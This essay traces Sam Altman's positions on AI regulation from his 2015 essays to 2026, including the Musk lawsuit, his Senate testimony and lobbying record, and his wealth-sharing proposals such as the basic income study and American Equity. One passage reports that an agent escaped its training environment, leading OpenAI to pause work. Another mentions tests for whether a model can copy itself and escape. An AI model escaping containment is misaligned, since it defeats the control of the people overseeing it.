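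Alexander granted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it, because openness would prevent anyone from getting a monopoly. But if AI could go from roughly animal to superhuman intelligence within weeks, he argued, rival AIs would have no time to balance each other. And if nobody could control such a machine, it would hardly matter who owned it.

His objection was especially awkward for Altman, who had warned in February that progress might suddenly "go vertical". Open publication would also have undermined part 2, because no agency can enforce a checkpoint on people who have already downloaded what they need to get past it.

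The founders took the objection seriously in private. In January 2016 Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk answered, "Yup." This position answered much of Alexander's objection, but it differed from what Altman had told the public a few weeks earlier.

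### The essays in court

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, and the next year OpenAI created a for-profit arm. In February 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for abandoning what he called their founding agreement. Musk quoted both *Machine intelligence* essays, including the line about the greatest threat to humanity, to argue that Altman had "purported to share" his fears and so won his support. He dropped that case in June 2024 and brought another in federal court. The *First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed that November, went further and alleged that Altman had "feigned altruism" to get money and recruits, and that he had begun by "testing the waters" with the open letter.

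The essays are weak evidence that Altman tricked Musk, since he might well have written them either to attract Musk or because he believed them. He had already blogged about the importance of general machine intelligence a year before. The founding agreement was also less settled than Musk suggested. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Musk wrote that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

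No court has decided who was right about this. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot (Fortune, 2026). She did dismiss it, and Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

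### Altman's requests since 2023

Altman came closest to his 2015 position on 16 May 2023, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee six months after the release of ChatGPT. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that he might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his reply and did not correct him.

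Six days later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI called for an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. That month Altman also signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. Unlike a letter that Musk had signed in March, the statement did not ask for a pause.

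In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (2023), Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, accused Altman of asking governments to help OpenAI corner the market and to exempt everything below a "significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. The two charges are hard to reconcile, because a company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would not exempt them. But the exemption also covered OpenAI's own products at the time, whose risks the essay compared with those of other internet technologies, so the strict rules Altman wanted would have applied to machines that nobody had built yet.

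By May 2025, the fear that rules would cost America its lead, which Altman had dismissed in 2015, had become central to his case. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that month, Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system in which companies needed approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz's wording invited that answer, and Altman still thought some regulation was necessary, but he had himself asked for licensing, a form of advance approval, two years earlier.

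Altman asked for limits again on 30 November 2026, when he and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI but also necessary to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each one. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

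They favoured perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Anyone can compute it, which suits Altman's 2015 request for regular showings. But it works less well for a limit "relative to people", because Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people already did worse on this task than quite small models, which were far less capable than people in most other ways. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

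Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, in a commentary with the same title. His criticism is fair to the text as it stands, because a limit without a number does not forbid anything. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mocked Altman for worrying about something he could slow down himself. Altman and Brockman answer that a laboratory that slows down alone falls behind. They wrote that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its training environment.

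### The five requests in December 2026

The United States has no new agency of the kind Altman wanted, and Congress has not passed a law on the most capable models. President Biden came closest to Altman's first request with an October 2023 order that required developers to report very large training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California now requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and summarize for the state any catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. Companies voluntarily let federal testers examine their models.

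The safeguards in Altman's second request exist mostly as company policies, which the companies can change. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, which is close to the disconnected computers he described. According to Landymore, hours before Altman's November proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait gives people time to object, but it is weaker than Altman's idea of requiring a person to approve each step.

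Nobody has adopted the three rules for the first SMI, and the industry has done the opposite by selling agents designed to affect the world. Governments do not reward compliance with public money for safety research either, so much of that research depends on the companies' own budgets. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligence, but disbanded the team within a year. No government has a long-term plan for coexistence with SMI.

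### Concern or positioning

The best evidence that Altman meant what he wrote is that he published the essays before he had an AI company to protect, when warning about superhuman machines could still make a technology investor look foolish. He also had people who worked on the problem check his drafts. He made the same promises about safety and regulation in private emails, but these are weaker evidence than private messages usually are, because he was trying to recruit Musk, who wanted to hear those promises. The September pause is stronger evidence than the emails because OpenAI gave something up.

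The argument that Altman's calls for regulation were positioning rests on what he and others at OpenAI did when particular rules were under consideration. Altman put off the regulation letter until he had a laboratory. In June 2023, a month after he had asked the Senate to require licences, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models, arguing that the federal government should regulate them. In the *First Amended Complaint*, Musk's lawyers credited OpenAI with "successful killing" of the bill. That overstates OpenAI's role, because Google, Meta and several leading Democrats also opposed the bill before the governor vetoed it. Brockman, who co-wrote the 2026 call for limits, has helped fund a political group that campaigns against state AI laws.

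Altman publicly expressed fear of superhuman AI long before doing so helped him sell anything, so the fear is unlikely to be a complete pretence. His support for regulation has been less steady. It has been strongest for rules on future machines and for international bodies, and weakest for rules that would soon have applied to OpenAI. He may not have seen a conflict. Someone who believes that AI is coming regardless, and that his own laboratory is the safest one to build it, can sincerely think that slowing that laboratory down endangers everyone. Altman held the first belief by May 2015 and gave the second as his reason for founding OpenAI.

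## How did Altman propose to share the wealth that automation creates?

In *The Software Revolution* (February 2015), Altman wrote that software would create wealth and destroy jobs, as technology usually does. He thought the industrial revolution had misled people about this because its machines happened to need huge numbers of workers. He wrote that people would probably find new things to do, but he saw no reason to expect software by itself to raise median wages. He also thought software magnifies the effects of ability and luck, so most of the gains go to a few people. He mocked the hope that Uber would create millions of jobs forever, since its chief executive was talking about self-driving cars.

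Altman gave no evidence that new technology normally causes job losses. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, gave the usual reply at a 2022 seminar with him, transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Gale said that through 250 years of technological change, the economy had kept growing and people had kept finding work. He thought AI might differ mainly in speed. If driverless cars spread over many years, drivers can move into other jobs, but if the cars all arrive at once, every driver loses work at the same time.

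Altman was sure in 2015 that governments would redistribute wealth, but he did not think this would solve "the real problem of people needing something fulfilling to do". He had no plan for that problem because he expected future jobs to be too unfamiliar to prepare for.

### The basic income study

Eleven months later he set out to test one kind of redistribution. In *Basic Income*, posted on YC's company blog on 27 January 2016, he offered to fund a researcher for five years to study what happens when people get enough money to live on, without conditions. He was fairly confident that some version of this would one day exist nationwide. He asked whether people would sit around playing video games or create new things, whether they would be happy, and whether they would produce more economic value than they received. He left out the effect on the cost of living, though he called it obviously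 important.

More than 1,000 people applied, including tenured professors from Oxford, Columbia and Harvard. On 31 May 2016, YC announced in *Moving Forward on Basic Income* that it had chosen Elizabeth Rhodes, who had recently finished a doctorate in social work and political science. She would start with a short pilot in Oakland, California, to work out how to pay people, collect data and draw a random sample. Recipients could work, stop working or move abroad and still keep the money.

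Rhodes, Altman and their colleague Matt Krisiloff admitted that a basic income looked hard to afford. They argued that if technology ever replaced enough jobs to make one necessary, it would also have made resources abundant and living much cheaper. But automation can eliminate jobs without creating much wealth. If a company replaces a worker with a machine that is only slightly cheaper, there is one more person to support and very little new wealth to do it with.

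YC's research arm later became OpenResearch, which The 19th (2024) described as a nonprofit laboratory founded by Altman. OpenResearch ran the full study in and around Dallas and Chicago, including some rural counties. The 3,000 participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month as a control group.

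The researchers divided the results among three papers. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) covers work, *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) covers health, and *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) covers spending and savings. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues revised their figures in January 2026.

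| Outcome | Difference between the $1,000 group and the $50 group |
|---|---|
| Labour market participation | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Hours worked | 1 to 2 fewer a week |
| Individual income, leaving out the payments | about $1,800 a year lower |
| Household spending | at least $300 a month higher, mostly on housing, food and cars |
| Net worth | almost no difference |
| Stress and food security | much better at first, but not for long |
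| Physical health | no improvement |
| Mental health | no improvement after the first year |

The $1,000 group received $11,400 a year more than the control group, and participants earned about 16 cents less for each extra dollar. Their partners and other adults at home also earned less, which brought the household's loss to 28 cents. After adjusting for unreported purchases, Bartik and colleagues estimated that households spent between 56 and 74 cents of each extra dollar. This spending and the lost earnings together account for most or all of the money, which explains why households saved so little of it.

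The answers to Altman's questions were less encouraging than he had hoped. Recipients used the time they gained mainly for leisure. They were more interested in starting businesses but no more likely to start one. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small improvements in the quality of their jobs. Recipients felt better than the control group in the first year, but no different after that. They went to hospitals and dentists more often, but Miller and colleagues found no gain in physical health, whether self-reported or clinically measured.

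Gerena (2024), in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, objected to many reporters' conclusion that guaranteed income makes people "less productive". He has an interest because he runs a charity that gives out cash, but the size of the effect supports his objection, since hours worked fell by only 5 or 6 percent. Vivalt and colleagues also calculated that a government would lose little tax revenue, so each dollar such a programme cost would still give recipients about a dollar of benefit.

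The study is good evidence of what a few years of extra cash do for poor young adults in today's economy, but much weaker evidence about life after automation. A thousand recipients scattered over 19 counties cannot move rents or wages. If every adult received $1,000 a month, landlords and employers would respond, and taxes would have to fund the payments. Participants also knew the money would stop after three years, which made it risky to give up a career. The drop in earnings grew during the study, so a permanent payment might reduce work more.

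Jobs were also available to participants, in years when wages for low-paid work were rising quickly. We can learn little about people whose occupation has disappeared from people who chose to work an hour or two less. A household of three, the average size in the study, also could not live on $1,000 a month, so OpenResearch never tested a basic income as Altman had defined it.

### A share of GDP

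Before the results were in, Altman proposed in a blog post, *American Equity* (27 November 2017), that every adult US citizen should receive an annual share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The payments would start at a few hundred dollars each and rise to between 10 and 20 percent of GDP in total by the time GDP per head had doubled. Because the payments would grow with the economy, he thought they would give all Americans a common interest in the country's success, as shares do for the owners of a company.

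GDP in 2017 was about $19.6 trillion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and there were roughly 230 million adult citizens, according to Census Bureau surveys from the time. Ten percent of GDP would have given each of them about $8,500, and 20 percent about $17,000. Once GDP per head had doubled, the payments would be about $17,000 to $34,000 in 2017 dollars. Even $17,000 exceeds the 2017 federal poverty guideline for a person living alone, which was $12,060. But children would get nothing, so a lone parent with two children would receive only one payment, and the guideline for that family was $20,420. At 10 percent, the payment alone would therefore not have eliminated absolute poverty, contrary to what Altman said.

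It would also have come late, since GDP per head takes about 47 years to double if it grows by 1.5 percent a year. Altman wanted the payments to help people through the move from existing jobs to new ones, but unless automation sped up growth a great deal, many of the people who lost their jobs would have retired by then.

A more basic objection is that GDP is a flow of output, not a fund that anyone owns, and nearly all of it already reaches somebody as wages, profits or rent. Altman granted that the United States is not a company but thought a similar model could work. Shareholders, however, own a claim on a company's assets, while citizens under American Equity would have only a promise from Congress to tax people and hand out the proceeds, which a later Congress could withdraw. The plan would also give each person little incentive to produce more. Someone whose extra work added $1,000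 to GDP would raise their own payment by less than a ten-thousandth of a cent, so any common interest would have to affect how people vote.

Altman admitted that the plan needed "a lot of new funding." In a footnote, he suggested taxing capital and labour at the same rates, and perhaps eventually replacing some existing aid. At full size, the plan would need at least three-fifths of the $3.3 trillion or so (17 percent of GDP) that the federal government collected in 2017, and possibly more than all of it. Taxing capital gains and dividends like wages would have raised roughly $100 billion a year, enough for the first few hundred dollars per person but only about a twentieth of what the cheaper target required. Replacing existing aid would save more, but anyone who now receives more than the flat payment would lose money.

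On immigration, Altman wrote only that there would be "difficult consequences" to discuss. Each new citizen would receive a share, so one who added less than the average to GDP would slightly lower everyone else's payment. A foreign worker who never became a citizen would add to GDP without receiving a share. Voters would therefore have a financial reason to admit foreign workers but refuse them citizenship, even though the plan was meant to create a fair, inclusive system.

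### From GDP to company shares

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay he published in March 2021 as head of OpenAI, Altman proposed sharing the value of two things that people do own, companies and land. The title refers to the trend by which computer chips double in power about every two years, because he expected AI to make most goods cheaper in a similar way. His proposed American Equity Fund would collect 2.5 percent of the value of large companies each year, payable in shares, and 2.5 percent of the value of private land, payable in cash. Every adult citizen would receive some of the shares and some of the cash.

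Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, and assumed both would double in ten years. A 2.5 percent tax on the resulting $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. He allowed for the tax lowering those values and arrived at about $13,500 per adult.

Gale liked the idea of making everyone an owner but expected wealthy people to move their money into things the fund did not tax, such as gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that he didn't much mind, because a yacht does not compound in value the way a company can. His reply is weaker for gold and paintings, which can gain value for decades. Gale also doubted that everything would get cheaper, since a haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago. If health care and education are similarly hard to speed up, $13,500 will buy less than Altman hoped. Altman told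 the seminar to take his technological predictions seriously but said that his economic and policy ones were "probably bad".

Another participant asked why it mattered whether people received shares or money. Altman answered that if you give someone $3,000 and Amazon's stock then rises 25 percent, they resent Jeff Bezos for getting richer, but if you give them one Amazon share, they are delighted. Gale saw little difference in the short run, though he thought people would be more likely to save shares than cash. The OpenResearch results give some reason to doubt that they would save the shares, since the people it studied saved almost nothing. Poor households might well sell their shares to pay the rent, and if the law prevented them from selling, the shares would do little to help them pay it.

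The economist Daniel Susskind raised a worry that Altman had expressed in 2015, that people who live on payments may have no way to contribute to society. Altman agreed that basic income was "only half the solution" and that meaning mattered as much or more. Seven years after expressing the worry, he still had no policy to address it, but he hoped people would make art and games, and help decide which values AI should have.

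### A stake in AI companies

By 2026 Altman sounded less sure how to share the wealth. Fortune (2026) reported that in March he said capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this balance changes if people can't outwork a computer chip. If there were an easy answer that everyone accepted, he said, "we'd have done it by now".

The next month OpenAI published a set of policy ideas, which it described in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "early and exploratory". One was a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. According to a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, governments and AI companies would decide together how to fund it. Tech Policy Press complained of "vague mechanisms". The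 complaint is fair, because the hard part is deciding who pays, and the plan is less definite about that than Altman's 2021 essay, which set a tax rate.

Altman was vaguer still in *Built for broad benefit*, which he wrote with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and published on 8 June 2026. They wrote that everyone should have a chance at "a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates", but they proposed no fund, tax or public stake. Their most concrete promise was to give everyone on Earth a personal AI, which may help people earn money but would not make them owners of the company that sells it.

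Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* says OpenAI had reportedly offered to donate between 1 and 5 percent of its stock after more than a year of private discussions with White House officials. In July, Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting 5 percent from each of the leading companies. President Trump had already spoken of giving "pieces" of the industry to the public.

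Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of 18 June would take half the stock of large AI companies through a one-time tax, ten times as much as Altman's 5 percent stakes. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimated that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. At the same valuations and payout rate, Altman's stakes would yield about $100 a person, less than the few hundred dollars he had suggested as a start in 2017. The tax Altman proposed in 2021 was far more ambitious, because if citizens had kept all the shares it brought in, they would have owned half of every large company after about 27 years.

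Sanders's $1,000 is doubtful too. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted that the fund could not sell its stock, so the money would have to come from dividends, and that many AI firms make no profit. Even very profitable technology companies rarely pay out close to 5 percent of their market value in a year.

Sanders also wanted the public to be able to block harmful decisions through the fund's votes, which he said went further than anything Altman had advocated. A government that merely holds shares would have the same conflict of interest as the regulators whom Altman once suggested paying in equity. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Ethan Zuckerman suggested that the companies might be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit, for which a 5 percent stake would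 be a low price.

In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans agreed that the government should make AI companies hand over half their stock, according to Fortune (2026). But the various plans were all still proposals when Cameron (2026) reviewed them in October in *Silicon Valley Socialism*.

In 2026 Altman said, "I no longer believe in universal basic income as much as I once did," in remarks quoted by the newsletter writer Nicolle Weeks. He said a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need", and that he preferred collective ownership of computing power, company shares or something else. Anthropic's Dario Amodei still lists a tax-funded universal basic income among the measures that may be needed if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

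Altman had been moving in this direction since *American Equity*. He reasoned, correctly, that a fixed sum shrinks relative to a fast-growing economy, while a share keeps pace. But a share also falls when markets do, and people who have lost their wages would have little else to live on. Computing power is stranger to hand out, since anyone who needed groceries would first have to find a buyer for it. Weeks worries that such credits would leave citizens dependent on the companies that honour them.
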